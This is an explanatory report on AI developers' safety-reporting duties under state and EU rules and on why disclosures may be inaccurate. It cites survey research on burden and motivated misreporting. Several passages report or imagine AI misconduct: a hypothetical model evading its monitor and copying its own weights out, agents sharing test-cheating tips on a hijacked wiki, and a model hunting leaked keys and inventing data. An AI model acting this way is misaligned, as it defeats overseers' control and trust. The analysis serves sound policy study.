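# Reporting burden and the accuracy of AI developers' safety disclosures

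## What AI developers must report, and what burden and accuracy mean

AI developers publish and file a growing number of documents about the safety of their models. These documents cover pre-release tests, rules for handling dangerous abilities, and accidents. For years the large developers wrote them voluntarily. California has required them since January 2026, New York and Illinois will require them from 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that explains how developers can meet similar duties under its AI Act. Developers write most of these reports themselves.

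California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that voluntary reporting had been uneven and that the state needed mandatory, standardised reports "to provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". But a company that owes many long and overlapping reports may write them carelessly, so requiring more reports could make the information less accurate. No known study has tested this directly by varying the burden on AI developers and checking whether their reports were true. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on business surveys and from audits of documents that AI developers have published.

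### One model, one revision, one incident

Imagine a developer in the spring of 2028, when all the rules described below will apply. It earns more than $500 million a year, operates in California, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU's code of practice.

On 3 April the company releases a new model. On 2 May its board approves a revised safety policy, which raises the level of biological skill a model must show before extra safeguards apply. On 15 May its engineers discover that the new model, while working on an internal coding project, hid its actions from the software that monitors it and copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, and the company takes six weeks to resolve the incident.

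How many reports the company owes, to whom, and how often it must write down the same fact depend on the kinds of document involved and on four sets of rules.

### The documents

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it went through. A system card does the same for a model together with its safeguards. The state laws treat the two alike.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks. Under California's SB 53, it is called a "frontier AI framework" and must cover ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using the model inside the company. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the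 death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A transparency report accompanies a new model. Much of it is simple: the developer's web address and a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The EU's counterpart, the Model Report, is more demanding. A developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and name the conditions under which the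 justification would no longer hold.

The two remaining types go to officials. A risk summary condenses a company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An incident report describes something that went wrong. All three states exempt both from their public-records laws, so outsiders will see only anonymised yearly totals of incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Researchers who want to check developers' accuracy therefore have to work mostly from system cards and frameworks. Developers may redact even those if they describe and justify the redactions.

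### Who must report what, and by when

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's legislature chose this design partly to limit the burden on smaller companies.

New York adopted nearly the same rules after amending its original law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature. The final version, which Davis Polk (2026) date to 27 March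 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the entire original article with one modelled on California's SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares whole paragraphs with that law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that, in the judgement of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two while adding a compulsory outside audit. Lawyers describe its timetable differently. Wilson Sonsini (2026) have most provisions starting on 1 January 2027, whereas Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) puts many of the substantive duties in 2028. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, explains the disagreement. The framework and the audit carry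 a 2028 date. Incident reports and risk summaries carry no date of their own, so they start with the act. The transparency report has no separate date either, yet a large developer must use it to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later. (In practice such a developer will already have a framework, because California requires one.)

In Europe, the AI Act imposes the duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way of meeting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may choose another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The relevant part of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes above 10^25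 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under this chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Signatories that also meet the American thresholds face overlapping requirements.

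| Duty | California (in force) | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | EU Code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Transparency report on the developer's website, by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Model Report to the EU AI Office, by release; up to 15 business days later if an interim report goes in first |
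| Changed framework | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Unredacted copy with a changelog to the AI Office, within 5 business days of internal approval |
| Incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm; then every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
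| Imminent danger to life | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Periodic risk report | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary to the state office every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule | Summary to the Agency every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule | Updated Model Report at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
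| Company details | None | Disclosure statement every 2 years | Disclosure statement every year | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year; publish the redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | No yearly audit; outside evaluators' reports go into the Model Report |

The reporting deadlines start at different points. California's runs from the discovery of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, though in New York it can also run from a formal determination. The EU's runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

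The rules also differ on what counts as an incident. Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights is reportable under its own heading only if somebody dies or is injured. The Code has signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt, and it expressly includes a model's copying of its own weights. All three states, however, require a report when a model deceives its developer's monitoring, outside a test and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, while the Code has no separate heading for such deception. The imaginary incident of 15 May is reportable in America because the model deceived its developer's monitoring, and in Europe because the weights left the developer's systems.

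### Counting the filings

The count below includes one filing for each document that one set of rules requires the developer to publish or to send to one recipient. It excludes the company disclosure statements and the Illinois audit, which are due on a schedule rather than in response to events, and filings to any national authorities in Europe. The filings for spring 2028 are as follows.

| Event | Filings | Separate texts needed | Facts that recur |
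|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 4: three state transparency reports, one EU Model Report | 2: a system card, a Model Report | Risk assessments and their results; role of outside evaluators; expected uses |
| Revised framework | 4: publication under three state laws, one copy to the AI Office | 1: the framework, with reasons for the change | What changed and why |
| Incident | 8: California, New York, two in Illinois, three EU incident reports, an updated Model Report | 5: one state notice, three EU incident reports, the updated Model Report | Date of the incident; what happened |
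| End of quarter | 3: one risk summary for each state | 1: the summary | Risk from internal use |
| Total | 19 | 9 | |

The incident requires the most filings. New York and both Illinois offices must receive notices by 18 May, the AI Office by 20 May and California by 30 May. The AI Office must then receive an interim report by 17 June and, if the company closes the matter on 26 June, a final one by 25 August. The company must also update the Model Report, because the incident undermines the case it made in April for the model's safety. All seven incident filings include the date of the incident, but it isn't quite the same fact in each, because the states require "the date" and the Code requires a start and an end.

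The gap between 19 and 9 comes from reuse, some of which the rules expressly allow. In all three states, a system card or model card can serve as the transparency report. One card can therefore cover three filings if its summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires. In Europe, a developer may cite information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it in its Model Report, cover closely linked models in one report, and add later incidents to the report on an earlier, similar one.

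Other reuse is possible only because the rules happen to match. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, so one short notice can go to four offices. A single framework can satisfy all four regimes if the developer publishes the version it gives the AI Office and writes it to the strictest standard on each point. For example, New York requires a description "in detail", while California requires only a description. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, is roughly this kind of document, and draws first on the EU Code and then on SB 53.

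A developer cannot meet every state's reporting duty with a single filing. Each state has a clause that lets a federal reporting standard replace the state's own incident rules if officials designate it as equivalent. Even then, New York requires copies of the federal reports, and Illinois will accept only a federal standard that includes comparable outside audits. The clauses apply only to federal rules, so a notice to New York does not satisfy the duty in California.

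Under the California and EU rules in force in December 2026, the same events would trigger 10 filings. New York adds four and Illinois five, but the number of separate texts stays at nine because both states copied California's questions. For these four regimes, then, the spread of state laws increases the number of filings and deadlines far more than the amount of writing. That could change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that converge on published safety frameworks, and any state that words its questions differently would add a text as well as a filing.

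### Burden

Reporting burden is the work that a reporting duty imposes. Actual burden is the time and money the work takes, and perceived burden is how heavy it feels to the people who do it. The two can differ. For example, typing an incident's date for the seventh time takes seconds, but it may irritate an engineer more than an afternoon spent on a root-cause analysis that seems worth doing.

The count of 19 filings shows how often the company must report, but it is a poor guide to either kind of burden. A state incident notice is easy to write. It consists of the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and, in the standard form, whether the model was in internal use. But deciding whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" might occupy a dozen people for most of the 72 hours. The final EU report must include the chain of events,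 the model's outputs and inputs, and any safeguards that failed, and it probably takes more work than the four state notices together.

A company with revenue above $500 million can afford compliance staff, so a lack of money will seldom stop it from answering carefully. The attention of the few people who know the facts is scarcer, and those people may also be investigating the incident.

### Accuracy, and four ways to lose it

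A report is accurate to the extent that its statements are true, and complete if it contains something on each required point. A system card can have an entry under every heading in SB 53 and still be wrong in half of them. An outsider can measure completeness with a checklist, but measuring accuracy requires information that is usually held inside the company.

A report can fail in four ways, and the imaginary developer could manage all of them in one spring.

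A report could be true but incomplete. For example, the notice to New York might describe how the model evaded monitoring but leave out the copied weights. The state form has no line for stolen weights, so the recipient could not tell from the form that anything was missing.

A report that was accurate when the company wrote it can also go out of date. The system card of 3 April describes tests against the old biological threshold, which no longer exists after 2 May. The state laws require a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. The model has not changed, so these laws do not require a new report, and the card misleads a reader in June.

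A statement can be false from the start. Suppose the company tells New York on 18 May that no weights left its servers, because its logs seem to show that, and learns the opposite two days later. In all three states, a developer that finds new information "may" file an amended report, whereas the Code requires updates every four weeks until the matter is closed. An honest mistake could therefore stay on file in New York after the company has corrected it in an update under the Code. This might not be unlawful. The states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban, in the codified text at Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This report's standard of accuracy is stricter than the law, because an honest error still counts as inaccurate.

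A report can also be vague. If the revised framework promises "appropriate safeguards" at "significant" levels of biological skill, no fact could contradict it. California's law leaves plenty of room for such vagueness. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis of the bill that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The Code is stricter because it requires signatories' risk tiers to be measurable. Vague statements are hard to score for accuracy because they are hardly false but tell the reader almost nothing.

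These four failures describe what is wrong with a report but not the cause. A careless error is a mistake or omission that comes from too little effort. A self-serving error is one that makes the reporter look better. An error can be both, because the first definition concerns its cause and the second concerns whether it favors the reporter. For example, a tired writer who forgets to mention the copied weights has made an error of both kinds. A gap in a published document therefore seldom reveals its cause on its own.

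Inaccuracies in AI developers' reports have three competing explanations. The workload explanation is that people who owe too many long, repetitive reports stop working out the right answer and write whatever will finish the task. The self-interest explanation is that developers know the right answer but slant it, because the truth would drive away customers, damage their reputation or expose them to legal risk. The measurement explanation is that nobody knows the right answer, because the forms require facts about a model's abilities and risks that the company does not record or that science cannot yet establish.

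## The case that heavy reporting makes answers careless

The workload explanation comes from official statistics. National statistical offices send businesses long compulsory forms year after year and need to know why so many answers are wrong. Their researchers blame the effort involved rather than dishonesty or stupidity. In their account, answering correctly takes work at several points between receiving a form and returning it. Employees do this work alongside their other duties, and the statistical office sees almost none of it. When a form demands more effort than employees are willing to give, they put less into the parts nobody will notice, which leads to errors.

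### One answer's route through a company

In its yearly survey of businesses, the Dutch statistical office asked what each firm spent on heating, split between electricity and gas. To answer correctly, a company has to get that question to someone who can find the energy bills. In *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, Willimack and Nichols divide the process of answering such a question into eight steps. They worked at the US Census Bureau and built the model from interviews in the late 1990s with reporting staff at 30 of the largest American companies. Four of the steps (understanding the question, retrieving the information, judging whether it is adequate and communicating it) come from an older model of how one person answers a survey. The other four arise because the respondent is an organisation.

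The first step comes before the form arrives, when the company decides what to record. Companies keep figures to run the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards. A company will have invoices for its energy, for example, but its accounts may show only a single line for energy. A manager then picks a respondent. The person closest to the records is the best choice, but whoever is free is easier to spare. Some of the American companies gave the form to new staff as a training exercise. Next, the company decides how much of that person's time to give the form. The companies ranked statistical surveys fifth out of six priorities. Requests from managers and investors came first, followed by annual reports and filings with the tax and securities authorities, other periodic financial statements, and other regulatory filings. Only requests from outside government ranked lower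 than the surveys.

Respondents read the question only after all this, and they can save time here too. Those who had filled in the form before tended to skim the instructions for changes. When they were unsure what a term meant, they assumed it had its usual accounting meaning, which was normally right. Finding the data is harder, because the invoices may be in another department and the respondent has to know that they exist, know whom to ask and wait for a reply. Leaving the box empty or guessing is much quicker.

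A respondent who guesses must then judge whether the guess is good enough. Where a company did not record revenue by location, its accountants might divide the total among locations in proportion to payroll. That is a sensible estimate, but if an economist later found that revenue rises with payroll, the finding would partly reflect the accountants' formula. The respondent then enters the figure, and a senior person may sign it off. At the large American companies, reviewers compared answers with the company's published accounts so that outsiders would see a consistent picture. Such a review would catch a wrong total for revenue but would probably miss an invented split of the heating bill, because the company has published nothing that contradicts it.

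The model shows where careless errors could enter, but the interviews behind it contain little evidence that they did. Willimack and Nichols describe the reporters as conscientious and well trained, and found that they estimated only when company records lacked the detail. However, the interviews were group meetings that included a senior Census Bureau executive, so any accountants who had guessed were unlikely to admit it.

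### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. A respondent who satisfices gives an answer good enough to finish the task, without working out the correct one. In the mild form, people go through all the mental steps of answering, but less thoroughly. In the strong form, they don't search their memory or form a judgement, and pick an answer that looks plausible.

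Krosnick proposed that people satisfice more when the task is hard, and less when they are able and motivated. The heating question is hard because the respondent has to go to another department for the invoices. Ability includes knowing how the company files its energy costs, and motivation depends on whether the respondent thinks anyone will use the number.

A heavy reporting load could make answers careless in three ways. Finer detail makes each question harder to answer. As forms pile up, managers may have to give some of them to people who know less, and the people who know more lose patience with the repetition. So even a company with plenty of staff could produce careless answers if the work falls to people who don't know the records or see no point in the question.

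The theory does not predict every shortcut. Eggs, of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, and co-authors studied a panel survey in which interviewers' notes on people's welfare benefits contained errors. A large proportion of respondents confirmed the false information when the survey showed it to them. People with complicated benefit histories were more likely to do so, but the usual predictors of satisficing did not predict who would.

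### What Dutch businesses did with a long form

In *Not Willing, Not Able*, Giesen and Hak evaluated the Structural Business Survey, the compulsory Dutch survey that contained the heating question, and found companies answering carelessly. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office, sent out more than 84,000 forms in the year the evaluation began, and about 70% came back. The paper forms typically ran to more than 15 pages and had 128 items on average, ranging from 38 for small health-care organisations to 504 for large manufacturers.

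Giesen and Hak began the evaluation at the office, where they inspected 66 completed forms, held eight focus groups with staff and analysed a year of comments from 2,149 respondents. Complaints about the burden made up 30% of the comments, and another 27% concerned a mismatch between the items and the company's own records. One respondent objected to "idiotic questions about the quantities of steel and copper wire", which the firm did not track and needed days to work out.

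The researchers then visited businesses, where they watched eleven respondents fill in the form and interviewed twelve about forms they had already finished. The task took a little over four hours on average, but times ranged from 45 minutes to two and a half days, partly because the businesses differed and partly because some people took the job more seriously than others. Medium-sized and large firms left many boxes empty because finding the number did not seem worth the effort. Most respondents could have split their heating costs by fetching an invoice, but many did not bother. Several said they had made very rough estimates or knowingly entered wrong figures because finding the right one was too much work. They often added that one firm's answer to one item could hardly affect the national statistics.

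Giesen and Hak went through ten completed questionnaires with the respondents and judged every item. In 23% of the items, the respondent had either entered an incorrect figure or left a box empty that needed one.

The evaluation checked only ten forms from a survey that brought in nearly 60,000, and nothing suggests that the ten firms were typical. One misunderstanding can also spoil several answers, so a few confused respondents could account for much of the 23%. A bigger problem is that, unlike experiments on form length, the evaluation had no comparison group of similar firms given a shorter form, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from workload.

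In Giesen and Hak's study, errors were most common where the form required information that differed from what the company had on record. This mismatch also supports the measurement explanation, and in these firms the two causes seem to have worked together, because the mismatch created extra work that some respondents declined to do. Others did all of it. Many regarded accurate answers as a professional duty, and some cared more about accuracy than their managers did. Their care increased their actual burden, so a simple comparison of hours spent with errors made might suggest that burden improves accuracy. In their account, Giesen and Hak say accuracy suffers when people put in less effort than a form requires.

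Giesen and Hak advised reducing the effort the survey required. Statistics Netherlands cut the number of items, introduced an electronic form and used tax data instead of surveying small businesses. Replies then came in faster, and both actual and perceived burden fell. Giesen and Hak left it to later research to determine whether the answers also became more accurate.

### Answering "no" to avoid more questions

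A respondent who skips the heating invoice saves effort on the current question, but respondents can also give a false answer to avoid later questions, which is called motivated misreporting. Eckman, in *Motivated Misreporting*, classes it as a form of satisficing. It can happen wherever a form contains a trigger question (survey researchers call this a filter question), whose answer decides whether the respondent must report more. "Have you ever held a part-time job?" is a trigger question if "yes" leads to more questions about dates, hours and industry. The motive differs from embarrassment, the more familiar reason for false answers, which leads people to understate their drug use and to claim that they voted when they did not (Engel 2015, *Survey Measurements*).

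Researchers detect motivated misreporting by changing the order of the questions. In the "interleafed" format, the follow-up questions come straight after each "yes", so people soon learn that a "yes" leads to more questions. In the "grouped" format, all the trigger questions come first, so respondents cannot learn this before they answer them. If people say "yes" less often in the interleafed format, they may be dodging the follow-ups. But some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, so the extra yeses in the grouped format could be the false answers.

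Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, set out to tell the two apart. They sampled adults from German labour-market records and interviewed them by telephone between August and October 2011. Each person answered 18 trigger questions about clothes, jobs and sources of income. Every "yes" led to up to four more questions, so a person who always said "yes" could face 72 follow-up questions.

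Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, later reanalysed 1,200 of these interviews and give the size of the effect. People said "yes" to about 42% of the trigger questions in the grouped format and 38% in the interleafed one, a difference of slightly less than one question per person. (One of their tables has the two labels the wrong way round, but their text and regressions agree on the direction.)

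Eckman and colleagues then linked the answers to administrative data to see which format produced more accurate answers. The comparison strongly supported motivated misreporting and gave less support to the idea that people were agreeing out of habit. Eckman and colleagues concluded that respondents in the interleafed format learn that a "yes" triggers more questions and begin to say "no", but also found that this does not always happen.

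Other experiments have mostly had similar results. Bach and colleagues found gaps of six and eight percentage points in two rounds of a Dutch web survey, and a smaller, statistically weaker gap in face-to-face interviews in the United States. In *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) found that the gap grew with the number of trigger questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as the workload explanation predicts. But they too could check some answers, and were surprised to find no sign that grouping the questions had reduced error.

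A later experiment gives clearer support. Eckman and Kreuter (2018), in *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, questioned about 1,100 people in a German web survey on their past employers and the places they had lived. One group first gave the total number of employers and then answered four questions about each. The other group described one employer at a time and, after each, said whether there had been another. People in the second group knew that reporting another employer or home would lead to more questions, and they reported about one fewer per set of questions. For 679 people who agreed to the comparison, the researchers checked the number of employers against social security records, and the first group gave many more correct totals. Everyone in the sample had a record of employment, but 29 people in the second group reported no employers at all, compared with two in the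 first. The whole survey typically took about 20 minutes, so even a fairly short reporting task can produce this behaviour.

Hiding the follow-up questions only shifted the problem to the follow-ups themselves. People who had committed to a total began to skip the details, and by the seventh job or home they left an average of 2.6 of the four questions unanswered. Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2018), in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, found a similar problem in 59 test interviews at the US Census Bureau. Some people in the grouped format could not remember having said "yes" when they reached the follow-ups.

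Motivated misreporting is real, but it affects a minority of answers, and some of the evidence fits the theory badly. In the 2018 experiment, 22% of the people who had given a total up front volunteered further jobs or homes when they got the chance, even though this meant more questions. Bach and colleagues expected the people who were hardest to recruit to misreport most, since they presumably had the least patience, but found only limited evidence of this. Practice doesn't seem to make people's answers worse either, since Eckman reports no decline in quality over successive rounds of an American spending survey.

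### Trigger questions in AI rules

All of these experiments tested members of the public on their own lives, so applying them to AI developers takes an inference.

The rules for developers do contain trigger questions, such as "Was this change material?" and "Was this a critical safety incident?" In California, a large developer that judges a change to its safety framework immaterial does not have to publish and justify it within 30 days. For its incident of May 2028, the imaginary developer must make all eight incident filings if it answers "yes" under both the state laws and the EU Code, and none if it answers "no" under both.

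In some respects, AI developers face a stronger temptation to underreport than people answering a telephone survey. People in the experiments had to discover that a "yes" led to more questions, whereas a developer's lawyers can read in the statute how much work a report requires before any incident occurs. Grouping the questions would not hide that work from them. Survey researchers can also compare each recorded "no" with other data, but a developer that decides an incident does not qualify may leave no answer for the regulator to check.

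The questions are also vaguer than whether someone has held a part-time job, because deciding whether a change is "material" takes judgement. Suppose the developer had left its biological threshold alone and only changed a promise that it "will" apply certain safeguards to a statement that it "expects to" apply them. Someone would have to decide whether that change is material. Answering "no" would end the discussion, and a tired team could settle on that answer without anyone lying.

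Other differences make the mechanism weaker. AI safety reports are regulatory filings, and the companies that Willimack and Nichols visited gave such filings priority over statistical surveys. Several people will discuss a serious incident, so one employee's wish to finish work is unlikely to decide the answer. Sending the four short state notices takes little effort compared with the embarrassment of reporting an incident, so a company would seldom give the states a false "no" to save work. The mechanism is more plausible where a "yes" starts weeks of work, as it does under the EU Code.

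### The argument for lighter rules

Groups that want lighter AI reporting rules could draw on this research. Mostly they argue from cost instead.

Perault wrote *AI Model Facts* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so stands to gain if they have less to report. Perault argues that disclosure mandates burden startups most, because large companies already have the lawyers and policy staff to handle them, and that 50 different state regimes would widen the gap. Perault also thinks many proposed mandates would be unconstitutional because they compel companies to give opinions on contested questions such as future safety risks. Perault instead proposes that developers of base models (the models that other companies adapt) publish a short fact sheet, with any further disclosure voluntary. The sheet could list the release date, the date the training data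 ends, the supported languages, where the company is headquartered and perhaps some standard test scores.

A company could fill in most of that sheet in minutes, and probably accurately, but a reader would learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from the answers.

Perault makes one claim that mandates cause inaccuracy. A startup that adapts another company's model may not know how the original developer trained it, so a duty to describe the training could produce wrong or outdated answers. More time would not fix this, because the startup would still lack the information. Perault's argument about cost, however, suggests that companies would be careful. Because the law punishes inaccurate disclosures, Perault writes, companies may have to spend heavily to make sure their disclosures contain no errors. If so, heavy duties backed by penalties make reports accurate but expensive. The state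 laws also address part of the objection by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties.

Omaar (2024) wrote *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* for the Center for Data Innovation, a part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) that promotes policies to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation. The proposed federal rule would have required developers of large models to report on their development work, on who owned and held the models' weights, and on their cybersecurity. Omaar accepted that the government would benefit from this information, but objected that open-source projects often have no clear owner and that the paperwork could drive contributors away. Omaar does mention accuracy when arguing that a model's performance is a better guide to its risk than the computing power used to build it. That argument concerns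 which models the government should ask about and does not address whether overworked developers would answer truthfully.

The survey research would support narrower relief than either proposes. Willimack and Nichols concluded that burden depends much more on how easily people can get the data than on the length of the form, so cutting only the questions with easily available data would achieve little. The trigger-question experiments suggest reducing the work that follows a "yes", which would most obviously apply to the EU Code's series of incident reports. But the longest of those reports is also the one in which a developer must explain which safeguards failed.

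## The case that self-interest, not workload, distorts reports

A developer that must explain which of its safeguards failed has a reason to give a poor answer even when it has plenty of time. Telling the truth could drive away customers, delay a product or help somebody sue the company. Critics of AI companies' disclosures tend to suspect this motive first, partly because the companies that owe the most reports can best afford to write them.

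### Companies that can afford to answer

A large frontier developer employs lawyers, policy staff and safety researchers, and it has AI systems that can draft and cross-check documents. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models runs to more than 100 pages. Adding a paragraph to a document that long would take little work, so lack of time is a weak excuse for omitting a particular fact.

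Workload is a better excuse for a late report than for a distorted one, though not always a convincing one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google had still not published it a week later. The company may have lacked the staff to write up the results, but it chose the launch date and could have waited.

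Richer companies often don't document more than others, as they presumably would if resources were the main constraint. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted safety-related terms in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The count depended much more on who had made the model than on how popular it was. Cards from Google and Meta contained many such terms, while those for Qwen, from the Chinese technology giant Alibaba, contained few. Scores for written safety frameworks show a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 25% on governance and Amazon 21%, against 49% for Anthropic, a much smaller company.

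These figures measure what companies report, which may or may not be true. Wealthy companies are not always careful either, since larger firms in the Dutch business survey left boxes empty.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

An incident at OpenAI is harder to blame on workload. In 2026, some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a largely dormant German wiki for about two months and used it to share tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

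OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

A short public notice would have taken perhaps an afternoon to write. Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published accounts of six other incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys and then made up earnings data it could not find. OpenAI may have needed time to discover some of these cases, but it clearly had people who could write them up.

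OpenAI's staff may instead have honestly concluded that they owed the public no disclosure. Constantin points out that the EU Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover such events either. OpenAI said that the industry had no standard for disclosing them. The European Commission did receive a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

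But an unclear rule leaves a company free to disclose or stay silent. OpenAI had already told the public in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Representative Pat Ryan says that OpenAI then refused to answer when two members of Congress asked whether it knew of similar cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes that AI companies cannot be left to decide whether to disclose events like this.

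### Readers with power over the company

Statistics Netherlands has no stake in how much a firm spends on heating, but readers of a safety report can act on what they learn. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

They can also sue, as eight US state attorneys general did in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that the case concerns what the company said about the model rather than whether the model is dangerous. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to treat voluntary safety statements similarly.

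Such cases make false boasts more expensive, which should improve accuracy. They also give cautious lawyers a reason to delete true statements, since nobody can sue over a sentence the company never published. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that, without legal protection for those who report, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. The temptation to suppress results is probably greatest when a company tests its own safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may hold back stress-test results that point to weak safeguards.

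Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists intellectual property, competitive advantage and security among the reasons for limiting what companies reveal about training data. Publishing a monitoring system's blind spots would help people evade it. But an outsider who sees only a redacted paragraph can't tell whether the redaction protects the public or the company.

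If self-interest is the main problem, shorter forms could make reports worse. Suppose a model passes 18 of 20 safety tests. If the form requires all 20 results, the developer must either disclose the two failures or lie, but if it requires only a summary, the developer can write that the model "performed well across a wide range of tests", which is true but omits the failures a regulator most needs to know about.

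A developer can also hide failures deep in a long report, or leave out the argument that connects the results to the conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that the leading companies published strong results on dangerous abilities, especially in biology and hacking, and usually did not explain why those results indicated safety. A report's accuracy may therefore depend more on who chooses its contents than on its length.

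### Decoupling

A company can also file a truthful description of its safety procedures while working differently, a gap sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Having the expected structure brings trust and money. Following it to the letter may be inefficient, so the organisation keeps the structure for outsiders to see but does the actual work differently.

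Meyer and Rowan describe several ways of keeping the two apart. Managers leave professionals to work unsupervised, state goals vaguely, make inspections ceremonial and avoid collecting data on results. In their example, hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates.

An AI developer's safety framework might describe thresholds, a review committee and a promise to pause, but these may not affect a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade the companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. An outsider who knew only that the group existed would overestimate its power. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency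 Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's point that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong reasons to comply only superficially.

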